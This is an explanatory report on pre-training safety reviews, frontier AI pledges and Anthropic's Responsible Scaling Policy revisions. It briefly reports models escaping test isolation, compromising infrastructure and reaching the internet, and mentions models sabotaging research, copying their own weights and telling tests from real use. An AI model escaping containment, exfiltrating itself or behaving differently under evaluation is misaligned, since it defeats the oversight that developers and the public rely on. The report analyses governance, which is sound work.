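# Safety checks before AI training runs and joint self-regulation by frontier AI developers

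## Where a safety check can be placed in the training of a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Since 2023 the largest developers have promised to review a model's risks before and during training and before release, and to agree on common safety standards. This is a form of self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules.

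Outsiders have trouble judging either promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test their most advanced models. They know least about models that only a company's own staff use.

### The life of a model

A developer first plans how much computing to use, on which cluster of chips, with what data and for how long. Engineers count the computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the total gives a rough idea of how large a training effort is.

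The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular use yet.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that works. Developers typically alternate between this kind of training and testing until the model meets their specifications. This stage matters more than it used to because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

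The developer's staff usually start using the model before its public release. This internal deployment can last a long time and may never lead to a release. Release, or external deployment, makes the model available to customers. Developers often update a released model by training it further. The stages overlap, and one model can go through several training runs, each of which is a continuous process of training on a computing cluster.

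### Which moment counts as "before training"

A review before training is a safety review that a developer must pass before starting or scaling up a training run, whichever stage the run belongs to. The phrase "pre-training check" is misleading because it suggests a check on the pretraining stage alone.

In 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and safety work, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI paused at a later stage of training. In August of that year, its largest RL run was on hold with no date for resuming, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any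 frontier RL run. A developer that pauses RL, unlike one that delays pretraining, already has a new pretrained model on its servers, which it has to contain and which somebody could steal.

Many existing rules apply only once a model reaches a certain level of capability or is deployed, so a company can follow them fully and still start a training run that nobody has reviewed. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold.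 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written with Californian and European law in mind, applies its risk processes to models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally".

By November 2026 OpenAI had divided model development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and it required a safety review to move from each stage to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Training is part of the research stage, so these reviews come after training, and a review before training has to be a separate step.

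### Why release is too late for some risks

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, explains that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. This makes it different from a car, which can be crash-tested just before sale because the danger begins when somebody drives it.

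Theft is the clearest case. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a thief who copies them has the model whether or not the company releases it. Employees may also misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. During training or internal use, the model itself may act in ways its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines.

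METR adds that security against theft has to be in place before a training run, because the weights that already exist remain worth stealing even if the company stops the run. By contrast, a company can end the risk from public or internal use of a model by stopping that use. METR regards tests before release as probably necessary, but it also recommends forecasting capabilities before training and testing for dangerous ones earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

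When METR wrote this, the danger from the model's own actions was mostly a prediction, but in 2026 it happened. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training through a network misconfiguration, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Customers played no part in either event, and a test at release would have come too late for both. A review beforehand might have helped, but only if the reviewers had examined the containment as well as the model.

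### What a developer can know before a run

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose before a frontier run: the expected start and end dates, the planned FLOP, the data, the location and power source of the cluster, the security measures, and the capability it expects the model to reach. The company could also say who will test the model and how many weeks the testers will have. Belfield argues that disclosure would add little work, since the company must already have all of this information to plan the run.

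A regulator can also check the items against one another. Scaling laws, the statistical regularities that relate computing, data and model size to performance, imply that a run's length, FLOP, data and expected capability should be consistent. If a company forecast a modest model but reserved an enormous cluster for half a year, a regulator would have good reason to ask questions.

METR's template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, describes one way a review could use such forecasts. The developer starts with its current model and sets it tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could do, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It makes a serious effort to get the model to succeed, including extra training on the tasks. If the model still fails robustly, that is evidence that it lacks the ability. The developer then works out how scores on these tests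 rise with training compute, and estimates from this how much further it can scale before the model crosses a threshold for which safeguards are missing.

The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal committee and a third party must both approve it, and the developer may not train beyond the limit set in the safety case. The developer must repeat the process for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (the amount of computing, adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model tested. If that model used the equivalent of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the next full evaluation is required at 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer must also repeat the process every six months, because developers can make a model more capable without a larger training run.

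METR offers these details as illustrations and warns that the stricter half of the template may be inadequate for the leading companies. Forecasting is a harder problem. Belfield concedes that scaling laws are inexact and that surprises can occur during training, so a company has to keep monitoring the run after it starts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. It also found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so a dangerous ability may go undetected in the tests that the forecasts rely on.

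Developers extrapolate test scores, but these do not predict whether the next model will try to get out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it trains. The security of the cluster is easier to assess, because the machines, access rules and network are in place before the run begins and an inspector can examine them without predicting anything about the model.

### Who can confirm that a check took place

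The weakest evidence is the company's own statement. It puts a commitment on record, so if a company names its testers before a run, anyone can ask afterwards whether they got the time they were promised. But the statement alone cannot establish that it is true. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out that third parties cannot verify these figures because OpenAI computed them on its own internal code.

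An internal second team can see far more. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards to top management, and a board committee oversees management's decisions. Such a group can catch mistakes that the builders missed, but it cannot prove to outsiders that it did so, and under OpenAI's rules management can reject its recommendations. There is some evidence that the board committee has real power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Those requests concerned model releases, however, so they do not show whether the committee could delay a training run.

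Outside evaluators can compare what a company claims with what it does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 may receive source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

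The four evaluators still depend on their host, OpenAI. Under the terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest. An evaluator can report on the runs it sees, but it would need another source to rule out a run that nobody mentioned.

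A safety check can use physical and computing records, such as chip logs, electricity use and satellite pictures of a site. Belfield notes that outsiders can often identify a cluster's power supply from satellite data, and argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training. The second claim looks weaker now that companies use more computing power to run their models. These records may show that a large run took place or that it stopped, but not what the model learned or whether anybody reviewed the risks first.

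### The cost of stopping alone

The central difficulty for self-regulation is that when a review goes badly and a company ought to wait, its rivals may not. Suppose that a pause by either of two developers reduces the shared risk by an amount worth *b* to each of them, and that the developer that pauses loses *c*. A developer then gains *b* − *c* by pausing, whatever the other does. If both pause, each gains 2*b* − *c*. When *c* is between *b* and 2*b*, both would be better off if they both paused, but each does better individually by continuing.

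Real companies have more complicated motives, but their leaders describe similar pressure. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by halting training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that common standards would remove this disadvantage for the more careful company. According to Mathur, Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

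Amodei also thinks that competition can spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then took much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party describing his own strategy, and it suits practices that rivals can adopt without delay, such as a publication policy, better than those that would set them back by months. He regards a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, a worry that an agreement among American companies would not reduce.

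An agreement also helps little if nobody can tell who is keeping it. A developer that suspects its rivals of training in secret has the same incentives as it had without the agreement. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary standard-setting to go better with embedded evaluators, because compliance could then be verified.

### The suggestion of 2023

Most of these ideas appeared together in one paragraph of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's February 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AI systems "generally smarter than humans"). OpenAI wrote that it "may be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems", and suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of computing used for new models. It also called for public standards on when to stop a training run, and for major governments to have insight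 into runs above a certain scale.

OpenAI said only that review before training "may be" important "at some point", which is easy to misremember as a promise. It called independent audits before release important without qualification. The company did not say who would carry out the review before training, what would count as failing it, or how anyone would know that the point had come.

The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* criticized OpenAI's plan by comparing it to a hypothetical promise from ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is unkind, but it points to a real weakness in the plan, since a company that decides when to start being cautious can keep postponing that date.

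One remedy is to set the condition in advance. Later in 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a practice called responsible capability scaling. A developer would specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular safeguards at each, and be ready to pause development or deployment if those safeguards were missing.

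## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges, and how far companies kept them

In July 2023, before the British document appeared, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These contained no thresholds. Eight more companies followed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, an overlapping group of companies made a second set of promises, which, unlike the first, mentioned training.

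### What the companies promised the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight commitments and scores the companies on them. The companies agreed to red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and to sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

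The red-teaming promise was part of a general duty to make products safe before public release. None of the eight commitments required a review before a training run or specified when a company would have to stop one. The promise to protect model weights came closest to covering training, since weights can be stolen long before release, but a company could keep it without considering the dangers of the model it was training.

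The promises about particular models covered only new ones. In July 2023 that meant models more powerful than any yet released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Without this change, a company well behind OpenAI could have trained a model far stronger than its previous ones without the promises applying to it.

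The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order on AI was revoked within two years, but nobody withdrew the commitments. They are separate from the accord that some of the same companies signed with President Trump in 2026.

### What the Seoul pledge says about training

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the Seoul pledge, lists sixteen original signatories. They include most of the large American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows additions up to 7 February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety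 framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Clause I commits the companies to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" apply only to training. A company that never assesses a model before training it can therefore say that it did not think an assessment was appropriate, and the pledge gives no one else a say in that decision.

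Under clause II, the companies set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. They check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They should take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give examples of situations they would consider intolerable. Under clause III, they also explain how they will keep risks within these thresholds, including through security for unreleased weights.

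Clause IV of the Seoul commitments is the strongest part of either pledge. Companies promise to develop a model further only if they themselves judge that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk that low, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Clause IV's pledge not to develop a model that is too dangerous depends on the optional part of clause I, which covers assessment before and during training. A company can decline to develop a model only if it has some idea, before or during training, of how dangerous the model would be. If it first assesses the model after training, it can still keep the model off the market, but it has already developed it. A company that meant to keep clause IV would therefore have to treat assessment before training as appropriate nearly every time. But a company could also skip that assessment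 and still comply with the wording of clause I, which would make clause IV meaningless.

In the remaining clauses, which concern accountability, companies promise to keep investing in risk assessment, assign people to the work, and publish how they are carrying out the pledge. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk.

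Two further passages loosen the pledge. The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies explain the changes publicly. The pledge also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory that has fallen behind the frontier could argue that the pledge doesn't apply to any of its models.

### What a promise that outsiders could check would contain

Belfield's list of things to disclose before a training run is his interpretation of this pledge. It combines the words "before and during training" in clause I with the duty of transparency in clause VII. He decides who should receive each item based on how much publishing it would harm the company and whether it would help an attacker.

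| Information before the run | Objection to publishing it | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates, computing in FLOP, expected capability | Rivals could work out costs, performance and release plans | The public if the benefit outweighs the commercial cost, otherwise the home government |
| Description of the training data | Rivals could learn of valuable sources, and copyright holders could find evidence for lawsuits | The public or the home government, on the same balance |
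| Plan for monitoring risks during the run | Details could expose weaknesses to attackers | The public, without those details |
| Location, ownership, power source and size of the cluster | Attackers would know where to aim, and rivals could estimate costs | The public where this is safe, otherwise the home government |
| Security measures | A full description would help a thief | The public learns whether security is adequate; the home government learns the measures |
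| Names of the testers, their resources and their time | Hardly any | The public |

Some of these items would help people who have to prepare. A government testing institute that knows when a run will end can keep staff free for that month. A description of the data would show whether the company included biological sequences, which affects whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen.

Competition law is a possible obstacle, because rivals that tell each other their costs and release dates may look like a cartel. Belfield thinks this problem should not arise when a company publishes the information or gives it to a government. Competitors that need to exchange security details could do so through a third party.

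With such a list, an outsider could check whether a company had assessed a run in advance and compare the forecast with the result. But the company would only have to disclose this information, and could still go ahead with the run after doing so. A government that received a worrying forecast would need some other power to stop the run.

### How outsiders scored the companies

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, and scored each of the 16 companies one or zero on every indicator. A company got a one if material it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored everything independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

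The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap exists because the promises were closer to what the first group was already doing. If they are right, a high score does not show that the pledge changed a company's behaviour.

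Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is too high to match its company scores.) The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report problems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. They were also the only two to red-team for every kind of risk the commitment named.

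High scores need careful reading too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also credited a company for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

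None of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators concerns a review before a training run, since the White House had not asked for one. OpenAI's 83% reflects red-teaming, reporting and similar work, and a company could score 100% without reviewing any training run in advance.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and broader. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and grouped it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

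These grades are much harsher than the percentages, mainly because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of a minimum step, whereas the index's reviewers judged companies against what they consider adequate safety. The index also gives credit for things that no company promised in Washington or Seoul, such as endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence and answering the institute's survey. The individual indicators are therefore a better guide than the overall grade to whether a company kept its word.

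One of those indicators directly tracks the Seoul pledge. Of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had signed the pledge and published a safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) had also signed, but had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed. Alibaba Cloud still received a better grade for safety frameworks than Mistral, because reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team.

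The index has an indicator for outside testing before deployment but, like the earlier study, none for review before training. The two most detailed scorecards therefore omit the part of the Seoul pledge about starting a training run.

### What public documents can miss

Both groups of researchers depended on what companies chose to publish. A zero from Wang and colleagues may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. This ambiguity is worst for the security of model weights, where companies have a good reason not to disclose what they do. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade investment in protecting weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The institute's grades can also be too high, since it could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were true.

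Ahead of the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which describes large investments in cybersecurity and "insider threat safeguards". Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ended a few weeks earlier, had found no adequate public evidence that OpenAI had a programme for detecting insider threats. The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI may well have had safeguards, but an outsider could not tell from one phrase in a progress report what they were or whether they worked.

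OpenAI's account and Wang and colleagues' scoring also differ on limitations. OpenAI says its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, inform readers about limits on performance, but Wang and colleagues did not give it the point for reporting limitations. The evidence is public, and the disagreement is about how much reporting is enough, as one would expect when the pledge never defined it.

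Most of the progress report concerns release. OpenAI lists its system cards, its outside red-teamers, tests of its o1 models by the American and British safety institutes, and a board committee that can delay a release. The report's one rule about development is that a model could be developed further only if its risk score after safeguards was "high" or lower. Deployment required a score of "medium" or lower.

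This is a real limit, and it corresponds to clause IV of the Seoul pledge. But OpenAI applied it to a model's score, so some version of the model had to exist first. In February 2025, a reader could learn a good deal from the report about how OpenAI had tested o1, but nothing about what it would train next. The report mentions a team that forecasts dangerous capabilities but includes no forecast, and it lacks the dates, computing budget and expected capability that Belfield lists for a coming run.

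According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. Outsiders may therefore have less information in future for judging whether companies keep their pledges. A company's score could fall because it publishes less, even if its safety work stays the same.

### Three disputes over broken promises

The earliest dispute was over government testers' access to models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that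 the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves", which did not address the complaint about Bletchley. Later in 2024, OpenAI let the institute test o1-preview and o1, so it seems to have been late in keeping its promise rather than to have abandoned it.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, but it was unclear whether this counted as a release. Google published the model card, which describes the model's abilities and test results, about three weeks later. It defended the delay by saying that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. A group of British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, which Google denied.

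Google's defence is reasonable on the wording of the Seoul pledge, because signatories promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly but set no deadline. It is weaker given the purpose of such reports. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* says Google disclosed in its model card that the model had improved materially at cyberattack tasks and had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold". Outsiders would have wanted to see this kind of result before people used the model, and people could use it just as well while it was labelled "experimental".

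The third dispute was over whether xAI, Elon Musk's company, had published its safety framework on time. It published a draft in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but the draft covered only future models, and xAI gave itself three months to revise it. It missed that second deadline and published the finished framework in August. Since the Seoul pledge required a published framework and did not forbid drafts, xAI could claim that its draft had met the original deadline.

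xAI's finished framework was more concrete than most. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes two of its numerical conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. The second condition is very lenient for a company that says it trains its models to be honest. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not named anyone with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, so they considered the thresholds non-binding.

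These disputes received more attention than the failure of some signatories to publish any framework at all. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, named six signatories without one in late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies might say they had no frontier model. That would excuse them from most of the clauses, but not from the promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit.

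### Whether reviews before training spread

Published frameworks became more common. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three, and by December 2025 there were twelve. The Seoul pledges probably contributed by giving the companies a common deadline, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started before then.

The frameworks are less impressive on timing. METR found that nine of the twelve specified when or how often the company would evaluate its models. Microsoft checks for warning signs during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and at least every six months. Amazon evaluates during training and before deployment, while Meta starts evaluating at the first checkpoint. At Google DeepMind, the end of a pretraining or later training run may trigger an evaluation. Naver aims to evaluate its models every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased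 sixfold. All of these evaluations require a model that is already at least partly trained.

OpenAI's framework comes slightly closer to an advance review. If the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it will choose a checkpoint at which to apply the framework. This requires an early forecast, but OpenAI does not promise to publish it or wait for anyone's approval.

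Eight frameworks contained conditions for halting development, but some of these conditions are weak. Nvidia mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary" but does not say when that would be. Google DeepMind describes when it would consider the risk of further development acceptable, but gives examples instead of requirements. Meta and Microsoft are firmer, and both say they will stop if they cannot sufficiently reduce a risk they have found.

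A few developers had something close to a required safety check between one training run and the next. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before substantial further development if a model passed a set score on a programming test at the end of a run. G42 said that it would pause work on a model's capabilities if it could not achieve the necessary security. Anthropic's policy at the time likewise barred some training until stronger security was in place. Such checks can stop a second run because of what the company learned from the first. For a developer that scales up gradually, this may be nearly as good as a review before training, but it is much less useful when one run produces a large jump in ability.

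Companies that adopted thresholds did not always supply what clause II requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Without such an explanation, a company that sets its own thresholds and can revise them later may choose ones that its next model won't exceed.

Another gap is testing before internal use. Most of the outside testing that companies advertise takes place before public release, and the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how such testing related to internal deployment. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. Any alarming finding would therefore have come when the model was already trained and in use inside the company.

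By the summer of 2026, according to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

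The companies can point out that the Seoul pledge lets their approaches evolve. They can also argue that stopping while rivals continue would put them at a disadvantage. This second argument is a serious one for a joint commitment, but it is much harder to reconcile with clause IV, in which each company promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, with no exception for what its competitors were doing.

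## Anthropic's promise to pause training, and what replaced it in 2026

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul pledge, Anthropic made a similar promise on its own. It became the first major AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" required for their level of danger. It defined scaling as any broad gain in capability, whether from more computing or better algorithms, so the promise still applied if a new training method produced more capable models on the same chips.

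In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the idea and called its promise to pause training perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with conditions that depend largely on its competitors.

### How version 1.0 could stop a training run

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks that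 tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Each level had two sets of safeguards. Deployment measures governed how customers or staff used a model. Containment measures, mostly security against theft, governed possession of a model, and Anthropic had to have them in place before it trained one at that level. ASL-3 required security that made attackers without state backing, such as criminals, unlikely to steal the weights and prevented states from stealing them without great expense. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not lower its level, since a thief could probably train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

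Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. It aimed to design tests that would give warning with a sixfold buffer of effective compute before the real danger began.

Suppose that ASL-3 abilities would appear at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests raise an alarm from 10 units upwards. A model tested at 9 units passes and is next tested at 36 units, where it sets off the alarm. This is well past the alarm level but still short of 60, so Anthropic can stop in time. In the worst case, a model passes just below the alarm level and is next tested at four times that level, which leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before ASL-3 abilities would appear.

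After an alarm, Anthropic would continue training if the ASL-3 containment measures were ready. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the tests were too sensitive, it would write better ones, amend the policy and resume. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay on hold until the containment measures were ready. If the model had already passed ASL-3, the company would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

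These measures could stop a training run already under way, or the next one. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities internally before training it, and listed safety reviews of new training runs among the procedures it would document and test. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. These promises were more specific than anything in the two joint pledges, but the forecasts were for executives and the board, and Anthropic said they were not "hard commitments".

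### Revisions before 2026

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to train dangerous models without safeguards but changed how a pause would come about. Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold buffer, later explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It would now make a general case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance.

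Anthropic had already struggled to follow the original rules. When it published version 2.0, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. The delay hardly matters, but the missing buffer is more serious because without it, passing the tests is little evidence of how much further training can safely go.

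In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, saying that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk. Eight days later it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. The reasons for the two changes may be good, but the timing was awkward because both requirements would soon have applied. However, Anthropic did have safeguards ready to put into effect, and it credits the policy with forcing that kind of work.

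The promise was still in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless adequate safeguards were in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI likewise counts the commitment to pause as part of every version through May 2025.

By then Anthropic's models were getting close to the next threshold, which concerned AI that can do AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later.

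### What version 3 removed and what it kept

Anthropic removed its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. It also stopped defining future safety levels with fixed lists of controls. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, instead separates what the company plans to do in any case from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

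What Anthropic recommends for the industry differs greatly from what it plans to do itself when AI can automate research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, even a team backed by a leading state. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. A company could complete the research and still have weights that a state could steal.

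An appendix contains the remaining promises to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | It will delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
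| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help make biological weapons but had not crossed that threshold would not trigger either of the first two promises, though Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards for such models.

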